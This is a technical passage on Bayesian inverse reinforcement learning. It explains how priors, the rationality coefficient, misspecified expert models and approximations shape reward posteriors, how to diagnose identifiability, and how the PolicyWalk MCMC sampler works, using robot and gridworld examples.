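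A Gaussian prior on reward weights is also a Gaussian process prior on the reward, with covariance σ²φ(x)·φ(x′), so it depends on the units of the features. Measuring distance in kilometres instead of metres while keeping σ = 1 for its weight reduces the prior standard deviation of the reward per metre by a factor of 1,000.

### The forms a posterior takes

Markov chain Monte Carlo explores the posterior by a random walk and produces a list of sampled weight vectors. The share of samples with some property estimates the posterior probability of that property, and a planner can compute a policy for each sample. For the robot, the sampled values of (d, h) might include (0.9, −0.1), (0.2, −0.8) and (1.4, 0.4). Separate plots of d and h would show two wide distributions, even though d − h is 1 in every sample.

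A Gaussian summarises the posterior by a mean and a covariance matrix. For 20 weights, the matrix contains 20 variances and 190 distinct covariances. Suppose the robot's observer starts with independent standard Gaussian priors on d and h, then estimates d − h from 1,000 decisions with a standard error of 0.08. In the posterior, d and h each have a standard deviation of 0.71, and their correlation is 0.99. A Gaussian without correlations cannot represent this. If it keeps both standard deviations at 0.71, it implies a standard deviation of 1.0 for the difference, 12 times too large. If it shrinks both to 0.08, it gets the difference roughly right but wrongly implies that the level is well known. The fitting method determines which error occurs. Even with correlations, one Gaussian cannot reproduce the two peaks of the Beta example or the sharp boundary of a feasible set.

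The third form is a distribution over Q-values, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use. In a discounted MDP, every table of Q-values is the optimal one for exactly one expected reward:

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)]

For the robot, Q-values of 9 for going, 8.1 for waiting and 10 for charging give rewards of 9 − 9 = 0, 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 and 10 − 9 = 1. Computing rewards from Q-values takes a single step, whereas the reverse requires solving the MDP. A distribution over Q-values therefore gives one over rewards with little computation. If the Q-values are jointly Gaussian, the rewards are generally not, because computing them involves a maximum over the next state's Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues therefore approximate this maximum by another Gaussian.

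Correlations matter even more in this form. An uncertainty of 0.71 about the level of the robot's rewards becomes about 7.1 in every Q-value, since each sums ten steps' worth of discounted reward. The Q-values rise and fall together, so most of this uncertainty cancels in the equation above and leaves 0.71 again. An observer who treated the Q-values as independent would get 9.5 instead of 0.71.

If rewards depend only on the state, there are more Q-values than unknown rewards, so most tables of Q-values would imply rewards that vary by action. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by using a distribution over state values, one per state.

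Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, jointly sample a reward, a rationality coefficient and the resulting policy. One version of their method also samples the sequence of rewards that the expert received. Levine and colleagues use a Bayesian prior but find only the most probable reward, so their method gives no posterior spread.

### Why the normaliser depends on the reward

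The sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula changes with the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood of k observations as

p(D|R) = (1/Z) exp(β Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i))

with a constant Z. In a later proof they drop the normaliser entirely, which confirms that they treat it as the same for all rewards.

What follows is a derivation from these formulas, not a result that they report. Adding c to every reward raises each Q-value by c/(1 − γ). The sum over k observations rises by kc/(1 − γ), so the likelihood grows by a factor of

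exp(βkc/(1 − γ))

although every action is exactly as probable as before. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and 30 observations, the factor is exp(300c). Under a uniform prior, the density then rises so steeply along the robot's ridge that the level typically lies within about 0.003 of its upper limit. Someone who judged the posterior by its width would conclude that the demonstrations had determined the level very precisely, when they contain no information about it.

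The error also affects quantities that behaviour can reveal. Raising any state's reward never lowers a Q-value, so the formula reaches its maximum when every state has the highest reward allowed. Under a uniform prior, the most probable reward would therefore make all actions equally good, whatever the expert did.

The softmax form removes the problem because its denominator sums over actions. Adding c multiplies both numerator and denominator by exp(βc/(1 − γ)), which cancels. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use this form, as do Bajgar and colleagues. Levine and colleagues use the corresponding form for a maximum-entropy expert, where the log-likelihood is the sum of Q_soft(s,a) − V(s).

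Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the 2007 method's likelihood an "ad hoc choice" and probably its weakest point. They compared their own method with it on two kinds of random environment, averaging over 100 runs. Their basic method produced policies that outperformed the expert on the expert's own reward, while the 2007 method improved only slightly on its initial reward. They attribute this to the 2007 method's restrictive prior, but the missing normaliser is another plausible cause. The two methods differ in several ways, including whether β is treated as unknown, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

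### Scale and the rationality coefficient

Behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward, so assuming a value for β sets the scale of the inferred reward. If the robot's observer assumes β = 5 instead of β = 1, and the prior is weak, an estimate of 1.00 ± 0.08 for d − h becomes 0.20 ± 0.016, which makes the posterior five times narrower even though the observer has learned nothing more.

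With an informative prior, β also determines how much weight the prior has. Suppose each reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Writing R′ = βR turns the problem into one with a rationality coefficient of 1 and a prior standard deviation of βσ. Predictions about behaviour depend only on this product, so assuming β = 2 and σ = 1 is equivalent to assuming β = 1 and σ = 2. Bajgar and colleagues started the prior standard deviation at 50 for a lunar landing game, where a landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, and at 1 for a driving simulator with much smaller rewards. An observer would need to know the size of the rewards beforehand to choose σ this way.

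Ramachandran and Amir overlook the connection between reward scale and β. To prove that their sampler is fast, they shrink the range of possible rewards as the number of states grows, and they write that this is hardly a restriction because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. Shrinking the rewards preserves the optimal policy of each reward function, but it changes the posterior unless β rises by the same factor. With 100 states, rewards between −0.01 and 0.01, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, no two Q-values differ by more than 0.2. The best action is therefore at most 1.22 times as probable as the worst, and no reward function in the range can explain an expert who reliably chooses well.

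Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat β as unknown and give it a prior density of exp(−β), with rewards uniform between 0 and 1. In the robot example, this approach shows the uncertainty about scale but does not remove it. If the robot goes to the dock 71% of the time, unlimited data show that β(d − h) = 1. Since d − h cannot exceed 1, β must be at least 1, but the data do not narrow it further. Under these priors, the posterior mean is about 2.1 for β and 0.55 for d − h. A different prior on β would change these means but not the predicted behaviour.

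Bajgar and colleagues tested what happens when an observer assumes the wrong β. They chose four values that produced gridworld experts ranging from random to optimal, and fitted their model to each expert's demonstrations using each of the four values. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They measured the difference between the probabilities that the expert and the fitted model gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a less rational expert than the real one. Overall, a slight underestimate of β appeared safer than an overestimate.

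The product βσ partly explains this result. Lowering β moves predictions towards even odds between actions, which protects against reading too much into a few choices. But this cannot explain why an underestimate does better than the true value. Exact Bayesian inference with the true β and the prior that generated the rewards gives the best average predictions under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The advantage of underestimating β probably comes from the method's approximations or from the measure, which is not such a rule. The result is therefore a weak reason to choose a low β deliberately with another method. The observer had the true β in the study's other experiments, so they do not show how much a wrong value would harm performance.

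### When the expert model is wrong

A wrong β mostly changes the scale, but other errors in the expert model can make a posterior converge on the wrong reward. As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that minimise

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_R(a|s))

where d(s) is the share of decisions that the expert makes in state s, π is its real policy and π_R is the policy that the model predicts for reward R. The sum is zero if the prediction is perfect. If no reward predicts perfectly, the posterior still concentrates on the least bad ones, and the odds against any other reward grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

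A model of the expert can fit the decisions perfectly and still be wrong. The observer who mistakes the maximum-entropy robot for a Boltzmann expert estimates d − h at 0.51 instead of 1. After 1,000 decisions the standard error is only 0.07, so the true value is almost seven standard errors away. The observer can't detect the mistake from the recorded decisions, because the Boltzmann model can match any frequency of going with some difference in rewards.

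Skalse and Abate identify which errors in the expert model are harmless when data are unlimited. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann expert and wants to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β. If the observer wants only the optimal policies, the expert may follow any rule that gives every action some probability and gives the best actions the most, such as choosing the best action 60% of the time and any other at random. A maximum-entropy expert can violate this condition because it sometimes takes a worse action more often than the best one to keep more choices open. If the observer assumes an exactly optimal expert, no error is harmless for either goal.

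No standard expert model is robust to even a small error in the discount factor or transition probabilities, for the same reason that an inferred reward may not carry over to a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that any such error can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, or arbitrarily close to that, on their scale from 0 to 1, where two rewards 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated.

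This is a worst case, but ordinary rewards can be affected too. Suppose an expert chooses a reward of 1 now as often as a larger reward in 50 steps. If the expert's discount factor is 0.95, the later reward must be about 13. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer about 1.65.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a small change in the expert's policy can produce a very different inferred reward under any continuous expert model, meaning one in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. Their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which make the expert's choices nearly random. As they acknowledge, such rewards are unlikely in practice, so a prior that gives them low probability removes much of this sensitivity.

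These theorems concern unlimited data and do not describe posteriors. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives a direct demonstration with posteriors. The paper simulates a taxi driver on a 5 × 5 grid who plans with ready-made routes, such as driving to a familiar place near the destination and continuing from there. Up to five cells carried no penalty for entering, and the observer had to infer which. A standard Bayesian observer, who assumed that the driver weighed every move, had to infer the wrong penalty-free cells to explain the detours. As the number of trajectories rose to five, this observer grew more certain that the true reward was wrong. An observer who knew about the ready-made routes stayed confident in the true reward.

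Cundy and Filan then gave the second observer only a prior over possible sets of routes. With the correct β, it assigned a probability of 0.55 to the true reward, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard observer. This comparison favours the second observer, because the simulated driver followed exactly the model it assumed. The gain was much smaller on records of people playing a game of navigating between Wikipedia pages by clicking links. The task was to tell a player's real target from another page equally far away, and modelling ready-made routes raised accuracy from 62% to 66%.

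### Reward or irrationality

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that an observer cannot avoid such errors by learning the expert model from the same demonstrations as the reward, because behaviour alone does not separate what an agent wants from how it fails to get it. For example, the robot that goes to the dock 71% of the time may want to be there and sometimes make mistakes. It may want to avoid the dock and plan so badly that it usually picks what it likes least. Or it may want nothing and go 71% of the time out of habit. Any given set of demonstrations is equally probable under all three explanations, so observing it does not change their relative odds from those in the prior.

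Changing the environment could expose the habit, but it could not show whether the robot seeks the dock or tries to avoid it and fails, because the robot would act the same way in every environment in both cases. Yet a person who wanted to help the robot would have to move the dock closer if the robot seeks it and farther away if the robot is trying to avoid it.

According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for the simplest combination of reward and expert model always admits degenerate solutions. For the robot, one such solution reverses both the reward and the goal of planning, which adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Another treats the behavior as a habit, which needs no planning at all.

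A more promising reply is to use evidence from outside the demonstrations. An observer could study how people plan in tasks whose rewards are known, such as games with a score, and use the resulting expert model in other tasks. This assumes that people make similar mistakes in both settings. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the expert model and the reward in separate steps in 2019, but Skalse and Abate report that this attempt met significant practical difficulties. Psychology also offers models of people who discount the future inconsistently or dislike risk. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate expert model reduced the error in the inferred reward.

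None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, who ruled out only inference from behaviour without such assumptions. A Bayesian observer can put the outside evidence into the prior over expert models, for example by setting the odds that a robot is trying and failing to avoid its dock, rather than trying to reach it, at one in a million. Both hypotheses predict the same trips to the dock, so observing more trips doesn't change those odds.

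## What a wide or narrow posterior says about identifiability

The likelihood is constant along an unidentified direction in the space of reward weights, so demonstrations don't change the prior's shape along that direction. The posterior may stay wide there even after a million demonstrations. It may also be narrow, either because the prior was narrow or because the computation went wrong. The width alone doesn't establish whether the reward weights are identifiable, but a few further checks can usually show what produced that width.

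### The part of the prior that data never change

Statisticians argued about this long before IRL existed. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach" (quoted in San Martín and González, 2010). He was right in one respect, because a prior that integrates to one gives a usable posterior whether or not the data identify everything. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, accepts this but warns that some quantities have exactly the same distribution before and after the data.

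Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, splits the parameters into a part x that affects the data and a part y that does not. He shows that as observations accumulate, the posterior for x concentrates on the true value, and the posterior for y approaches the prior for y given that value of x.

### Two weights and one difference

Suppose two reward weights, w₁ and w₂, have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the expert's behaviour depends only on w₁ − w₂, and that the demonstrations are as informative as 100 independent measurements of that difference, each with error variance 1. Real demonstrations are choices, but a long record of Boltzmann choices produces nearly the same bell-shaped likelihood as these measurements.

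For Gaussians, the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, is the sum of a term from the prior and a term from the data:

I + 100·[[1, −1], [−1, 1]] = [[101, −100], [−100, 101]]

The data term is zero along (1, 1), the direction that raises both weights equally. The normalised sum (w₁ + w₂)/√2 therefore keeps its prior precision of 1 and variance of 1. The normalised difference (w₁ − w₂)/√2 has precision 1 + 200 = 201 and variance of about 0.005. Each weight's variance is the average of these two variances, ½(1 + 1/201) ≈ 0.5025. More data can bring it closer to 0.5 but not below.

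Looking at one weight at a time is therefore misleading. The observer has learned the difference between the weights almost perfectly and nothing about their sum, yet each weight's variance has fallen by half, as if the observer had half-learned both. In the usual summary, only the correlation of 0.99 between the weights shows that the observer learned their difference and not their sum.

A single number for total uncertainty can mislead even more. The determinant of the covariance matrix is the product of the variances along the two directions, 1 × 1/201, and its natural logarithm is −5.3. The logarithm started at 0 and falls without limit as data arrive, because one variance goes to zero while the other stays at 1. A falling log-determinant shows that the observer is learning about the reward in at least one direction, but the observer may be learning nothing in others. This applies to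 the reward behind a language model as well as to a robot's reward.

A better total adds up the share of the prior variance that the data have removed in each direction. Here that is 200/201 + 0 = 0.995. The total could approach 2 if the data identified both directions, but they identify only one, so it can never exceed 1.

Now approximate this posterior with a mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent. Variational inference usually chooses the variances s₁ and s₂ that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Apart from a constant, and with the means already matched, this divergence is

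½(101s₁ + 101s₂ − ln s₁ − ln s₂)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives s₁ = s₂ = 1/101 = 0.0099. This is the variance w₁ would have if the observer already knew w₂. The exact variance is 50 times larger, because the observer knows neither. The log-determinant of the approximation is −9.2, which is lower than that of the exact posterior, so by this measure the approximation looks better informed even though it is less accurate.

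| Measurements | Exact variance of each weight | Exact variance of normalised sum | Exact log-determinant | Mean-field variance of each weight | Mean-field log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 1 | −3.0 | 0.091 | −4.8 |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 1 | −5.3 | 0.0099 | −9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.50002 | 1 | −9.9 | 0.0001 | −18.4 |

The mean-field approximation makes the posterior too narrow in some directions and too wide in others. With 100 measurements, it divides the standard deviation of the normalised sum by ten and doubles the variance of the difference, relative to the exact posterior. If the true weights are drawn from the prior, a 90% mean-field interval for the sum contains the true value only 13% of the time.

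### Learning through the prior

The sum kept its prior distribution in this example because the two weights had equal prior variances. If w₂ instead has a prior variance of 4, learning w₁ − w₂ exactly reduces the variance of w₁ + w₂ from 5 to 3.2, although raising both weights by the same amount still changes no behaviour. A large positive difference now suggests a low sum, because w₂ varies more than w₁ under the prior. The quantity 4w₁ + w₂ now keeps its prior distribution, because it is independent of the difference under this prior.

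Gustafson calls this indirect learning. The data inform the observer about x, and the prior links x to y. Florens and Simoni (2021) use the same link in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. They average the likelihood over the identified parameter, weighting each value by its prior probability given the unidentified parameter, so the result can depend on the unidentified parameter. They also show that a prior can sometimes make a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense even if it is not identified in the classical sense.

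None of this adds to what behaviour reveals. An observer who gave both weights the same prior variance would learn nothing about the sum from the same demonstrations. The shift in the posterior for the sum is useful if the prior link reflects knowledge, for example that one feature matters more in most tasks of the kind. If someone chose the variances for convenience, the shift is a by-product of that choice.

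A bounded prior can unintentionally cause strong indirect learning. In the cleaning robot example, the uniform prior's bounds meant that a large difference between the rewards allowed only a narrow range for their level.

### After unlimited data

With unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on the set of rewards that fit the behaviour equally well, and the prior determines how it spreads over that set. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2016) extends this result to problems with no obvious split into x and y, where the limit is closely related to the prior truncated to the region consistent with the data.

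If the exactly optimal robot always goes to the dock, the posterior is the prior with the half outside the feasible set removed. The first trip makes this cut, and later trips change nothing. With independent standard normal priors, the variance falls from 1 to 0.65 for waiting and to 0.72 for charging, and hardly changes for going.

A credible interval, which contains the parameter with a stated posterior probability, can be narrower than the set of values that fit the data. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove that in large samples the region of highest posterior density leaves out part of the estimated identified set. Classical confidence sets extend slightly beyond that set to allow for sampling error. Suppose the robot's rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the dock is worth exactly 1 more than the hall. Any dock reward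 from 0 to 1 then fits, but under a uniform prior the central 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.95. A dock reward of 0.02 falls outside this interval only because of the prior, since it explains the behaviour as well as any other value from 0 to 1.

When the data only partially identify the reward weights, a 90% credible interval contains the true value 90% of the time only on average over many problems, with true weights that follow the prior. Gustafson (2011) shows in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* that, with unlimited data, the interval for a given true parameter either always contains it or never does. In the two-weight example, the 90% interval for each weight contains the truth exactly when w₁ + w₂ lies between −2.33 and 2.33. Every sufficiently large data set therefore gives a correct interval if the true weights are 1 and 0, and a wrong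 one if they are 3 and 2.

Gustafson also proves that surprising values of identified quantities do no harm here. The prior makes the difference between true weights of 4 and −4 extremely improbable, but the data correct that mistake. The weights sum to 0, so the intervals contain the true values. The failures come from the part of the prior that the data cannot correct, and users do not test that part when they check their prior against observed behaviour.

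Opinions differ on whether the shape of the posterior within the identified set is useful. Gustafson counts it as a strength of the Bayesian approach and describes Moon and Schorfheide as more cautious. In *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, Gustafson (2014) asks how much a distribution over the set helps with decisions, compared with the set alone. That depends largely on the source of the prior. Ignoring a prior that summarises rewards measured in similar tasks wastes evidence. But if someone chose a standard normal prior because the algebra is easy, the higher density it gives to weights near zero is no reason to act as if the true weights were near zero.

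### Why a posterior is wide or narrow

A vague prior can make a posterior wide, as can few demonstrations or structural ambiguity. The prior matters wherever the data are weak, and its vagueness may come less from real ignorance than from the user's reluctance to commit.

A narrow posterior has more possible causes, and some are mistakes. The table lists how the narrowness from each cause changes when the observer collects more demonstrations or widens the prior.

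| Posterior | Cause | More demonstrations | Wider prior | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Few demonstrations | Narrows | Widens while data are weak | Likelihood has slight curvature |
| Wide | Structural ambiguity | Stays wide | Widens in proportion | Likelihood has no curvature |
| Wide | Vague prior | Narrows only in identified directions | Widens | A justified tighter prior narrows it |
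| Narrow | Real identification | Narrows further | Hardly changes | Curvature far exceeds prior precision |
| Narrow | Tight or bounded prior | Hardly changes at first | Widens | Limits move with the prior's bounds |
| Narrow | Wrong expert model | Narrows further | Hardly changes | Predictions fail, or another model gives a different reward |
| Narrow | Poor approximation | Often narrows further | May hardly change | Narrower than prior and curvature allow |
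| Narrow | Chain that has not mixed | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Chains from distant starting points disagree |

Identification, a wrong expert model and a poor approximation can give similar results in the two middle columns. For example, the variance of the mean-field Gaussian shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as it would for an identified weight. If the prior variance rises from 1 to 4, the exact variance of the normalised sum also rises from 1 to 4, but the mean-field variance rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0100. A user who relied on these two tests alone would conclude that the demonstrations had identified both weights.

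A different approximation error arises when a method keeps only one estimate of the Q-values, because the reward can then vary very little. Bajgar and colleagues criticize a 2021 method by Chan and van der Schaar for this, since it learns a distribution over rewards but ties it to a single Q-function.

A chain that has not mixed is a danger when the posterior has a long ridge. In the two-weight example, the ridge has a standard deviation of 1 along its length and 0.07 across. A simple random walk must take steps of about 0.07 to stay on the ridge, so it needs roughly 200 steps to travel one standard deviation along it. If the walk stops early, its samples cover only a short piece of the ridge and make the sum look more certain than it is. Gustafson encountered a mild form of this problem when a standard sampler mixed tolerably but not ideally on both an unidentified model and a moderately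 identified one.

Too little data and structural ambiguity are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Gustafson simulated studies in which two imperfect medical tests measure how common an exposure is. The accuracy of the tests is unknown, so the model has five unknowns, but the test results can determine only three numbers. Splitting the population into two groups with different exposure rates makes the model identifiable. But when the rates differed by only 7 percentage points, 2,000 subjects were too few for the split to help. In one scenario, the identifiable model with flat priors had a typical error of 0.064, compared with 0.019 for the unidentified model with a rough prior that the tests were good but imperfect.

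In a second scenario, nominal 80% intervals from the identifiable model contained the truth in only 23% of simulated studies. Intervals from the unidentified model contained it in 4% or 91%, depending on which of two rough priors the model used. Identifiability guarantees that the reward can be recovered with unlimited data, but when a reward feature is nearly a shaping term, there may never be enough data to estimate its weight accurately.

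### Tests that separate the causes

The most direct test compares prior and posterior variance direction by direction. It first rescales the weights so that the prior is a standard normal, which removes the effect of feature units. It then finds the eigenvectors of the posterior covariance matrix, which are the directions along which the posterior is uncorrelated. An eigenvalue near 1 means that the data barely reduced the variance in that direction, and one near 0 means that they removed most of it. In the two-weight example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.005, whereas comparing variances weight by weight gives 0.5025 for both weights.

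*Discussion on identifiability and Bayesian inference* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, warns that this test alone can mislead in both directions. The posterior of an unidentified parameter can differ from its prior, as the sum's did when the prior variances were unequal. The posterior of an identifiable parameter can also overlap its prior almost completely if the prior was already precise. Suppose the observer knows a difference in rewards to within 0.05 and then receives demonstrations that measure it to within 0.1. The posterior standard deviation is 0.045, so the observer seems to have learned almost nothing, even though enough demonstrations would determine the difference exactly.

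Curvature avoids the second mistake because it comes from the likelihood alone. For a soft-optimal expert, let H be the matrix of expected products of feature advantages. The unidentified directions are the solutions u of Hu = 0, and H also determines how fast the observer learns in the other directions. With entropy weight λ, n demonstrations add approximately nH/λ to the posterior precision. If the weights are scaled to a standard normal prior, a direction in which this contribution has eigenvalue e keeps a fraction 1/(1 + e) of its prior variance. If 50 demonstrations give e = 0.01, the observer needs about 5,000 to halve the variance. That direction is identifiable, but 50 demonstrations reduce its variance by only about 1%. Small eigenvalues can change with the weights, so it is worth computing them at several posterior samples.

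Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same matrix, H, to measure error in the estimated weights, and prove that the squared H-weighted error shrinks in proportion to 1/n up to logarithmic factors. This measure counts an error along an unidentified direction as zero and an error along a nearly flat one as almost zero, so the weights themselves can still have large errors. The bound also holds when the expert model is wrong, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting weights, which may be far from the true ones.

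Curvature is uninformative when the expert is exactly optimal. The likelihood is flat inside the feasible set and drops to zero at its edge, so every eigenvalue of its Hessian inside the set is zero, even though the data have ruled out half of the possible rewards. The observer has to look at the inequalities that define the set instead.

Another test is to fit the model to a quarter of the demonstrations, then to all of them, and compare the posterior widths. In an identified direction where the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviation should halve. If the standard deviation in some direction levels off at a positive value as data accumulate, that direction has an unidentified part. When real demonstrations are scarce, the observer can count each one K times and leave the prior unchanged, a technique called data cloning that the blog post also describes. With ten copies in the two-weight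 example, the variance of the difference falls to a tenth, the variance of the sum stays the same, and the variance of each weight falls by less than half a per cent. Only the change in width is informative here, because cloned data contain no new information about the expert and so don't make the centre of the posterior more reliable.

*Discussion on identifiability and Bayesian inference* mentions a related proposal by Xie and Carlin from 2005, with two measures: how much one could ever learn about a parameter from data, and how much is left to learn. For either weight in the example, the first is substantial and the second is close to zero, which describes a posterior that is wide but has finished shrinking.

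Changing the prior is easy and works with any expert model. In the two-weight example, doubling the prior standard deviation doubles the posterior standard deviation of the sum but raises the posterior standard deviation of the difference by only about 0.2%. If the prior has bounds, the observer should move them as well, because any result that shifts with the bounds comes from the prior.

Some of the posterior's width comes from reward changes that never affect behaviour, and it disappears when these are removed. Computing Q*(s,a) − max_b Q*(s,b) for each sampled reward removes shaping. If the rationality coefficient β is unknown, multiplying this difference by the sampled β also removes scale. For example, samples with β = 1, 2 and 4 and reward differences of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively all have a product of 1. If β is known, scale affects behaviour and should be kept. Skalse and Abate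 define a distance between rewards that ignores both shaping and scale, so its average over pairs of posterior samples measures the width that remains after removing both.

If the remaining spread is small, the observer knows how the expert behaves in this environment. If it is large, the cause is too few demonstrations, an expert so consistent that the observer learns little from its choices, or a computational fault. The raw spread still matters to anyone who plans to use the reward in a new environment.

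To check for computational faults, the observer can run several chains from distant starting points, which should agree, and can look for a bad approximation by comparing it with a slow but exact sampler on a small problem. A wrong expert model is harder to detect. The observer can test the model's predictions on demonstrations held back from the fit, but a Boltzmann model can predict a maximum-entropy robot perfectly and still infer the wrong reward. Fitting a second expert model to the same data shows how much the inferred reward depends on the choice of model, even when the data can't determine which model is right.

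### A goal that may be good or merely an exit

A small experiment in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) shows several of these causes in one posterior. An expert starts in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid. The top right corner gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The cell between them gives −30, so the expert has to walk around it. The observer sees 50 steps of behaviour and places an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on each cell's reward.

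The posterior concentrated near the true rewards except at the goal, where samples included both positive and mildly negative values. In pairwise plots, the goal's reward was negative only when the other rewards were negative too. The expert may head for the goal corner because being there is rewarding, or because it avoids the negative rewards it would get at each step elsewhere. Two different samplers produced matching distributions for all nine rewards, so the spread at the goal is unlikely to be due to a chain that had not mixed.

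The shaping results explain the pattern. Add c to the reward of every ordinary cell and c/(1 − γ) to the reward of the goal. An expert that reaches the goal after T steps gains

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) + γᵀc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

which does not depend on T. An expert that never reaches the goal gains the same amount, so no choice changes. An ending fixes the level of the rewards only if the observer knows what ending is worth, and here the observer does not.

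Suppose γ = 0.9 and the seven cells without a stated reward give 0. Lowering every ordinary reward by 1.5 then lowers the goal's reward by 15, from 10 to −5, and doesn't change behaviour. If demonstrations had fixed everything except c, the prior would leave the goal's reward with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 9.6, and each ordinary reward with a standard deviation of only 0.96. All nine rewards vary along the same ridge, but the goal's reward moves ten units for every unit an ordinary reward moves. Someone looking at nine separate histograms might conclude that the observer has learned a great deal about eight cells and almost nothing about the ninth. In fact, the observer has learned how the goal's reward compares with ten times the reward of an ordinary cell. Doubling the prior standard deviation to 20 would double both widths, and further demonstrations would reduce neither.

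The posterior for the −30 cell's reward is strongly skewed, and in practically all samples that reward is lower than those of the two cells below it. The reward is identifiable relative to the others, because a Boltzmann expert's mistakes would eventually reveal how bad the cell is. But with the paper's default rationality coefficient of 3 and γ = 0.9, the odds of the expert stepping into this cell from the start are about 1 in 10³³. Nobody will ever see such a mistake, and a reward of −60 would produce the same 50 steps.

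## Sampling rewards with Markov chain Monte Carlo

The posterior in the 3 × 3 grid has no simple formula, and few reward posteriors do. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can still sample from them, because it needs only the ratio of the posterior at two rewards. At each step, the sampler proposes a move from the current reward R to another reward R′ and accepts it with probability

min(1, p(R′|D) / p(R|D))

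If the sampler rejects the move, it stays at R and counts R again. Suppose R is three times as probable as R′, and the sampler proposes moves in both directions equally often. It then accepts every move from R′ to R but only a third of those from R to R′. Once it spends three times as long at R as at R′, equal numbers of moves go each way, a condition called detailed balance, and the proportions stop changing. A chain that satisfies detailed balance and can reach every reward will eventually visit rewards in proportion to their posterior probability, though this may take a very long time.

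### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir called their 2007 sampler PolicyWalk. It moves over a grid of possible rewards with spacing δ and one dimension per state.

1. Start at a random grid point R and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions until no switch helps.
2. Choose a neighbouring grid point R̃ at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R̃.
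4. If some action now beats the one that π takes, repair the policy by running policy iteration from π. Otherwise keep π.
5. Accept or reject R̃ by the rule above, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 takes little compute because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. For a cleaning robot that always goes to the dock, going is worth h + 9d and waiting is worth 1.9h + 8.1d, where d and h are the rewards per step at the dock and in the hall. Going stays optimal as long as d is at least h. If the walk starts at d = 1 and h = 0 with δ = 0.1, the policy needs no repair for at least the first ten moves. Ramachandran and Amir expect repairs to be quick too, since the new policy usually differs only slightly from the old one.

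Ramachandran and Amir checked the samples on an MDP with 16 states. They also generated many rewards and kept those that had led the expert to the same trajectory. Scatter plots of two states' rewards looked very similar for the two methods. This is a sensible test, but it covers only two of the 16 rewards and relies on comparing plots by eye. They also compared PolicyWalk with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. PolicyWalk's average rewards were closer to the true rewards and led to better policies. An accurate average doesn't show that the spread around it is right, particularly when the likelihood lacks the proper normaliser.

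### What the mixing theorem guarantees

A chain has mixed when its distribution no longer depends noticeably on where it started. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps, where N is the number of states. The theorem assumes a uniform prior on rewards between −Rmax and Rmax and requires Rmax to be O(1/N), so the range of allowed rewards must shrink as the number of states grows.

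The proof relies on a 1993 result by David Applegate and Ravi Kannan. Let f be the logarithm of the posterior density, ignoring constants. Suppose f changes by at most K times the largest change in any one reward, and never dips more than b below the straight line between two of its values. The walk then mixes in

O(N² Rmax² K² e^(2b) log 1/ε)

steps. A function whose highest and lowest values differ by at most b always passes the second test. Since no Q-value is larger in size than Rmax/(1 − γ), the sum of N terms βQ*(s,a) has a range of at most

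b = 2βN·Rmax/(1 − γ)

Setting Rmax = c/N makes this 2βc/(1 − γ), which no longer depends on N. The slope K is of order N, so the remaining factors multiply to N².

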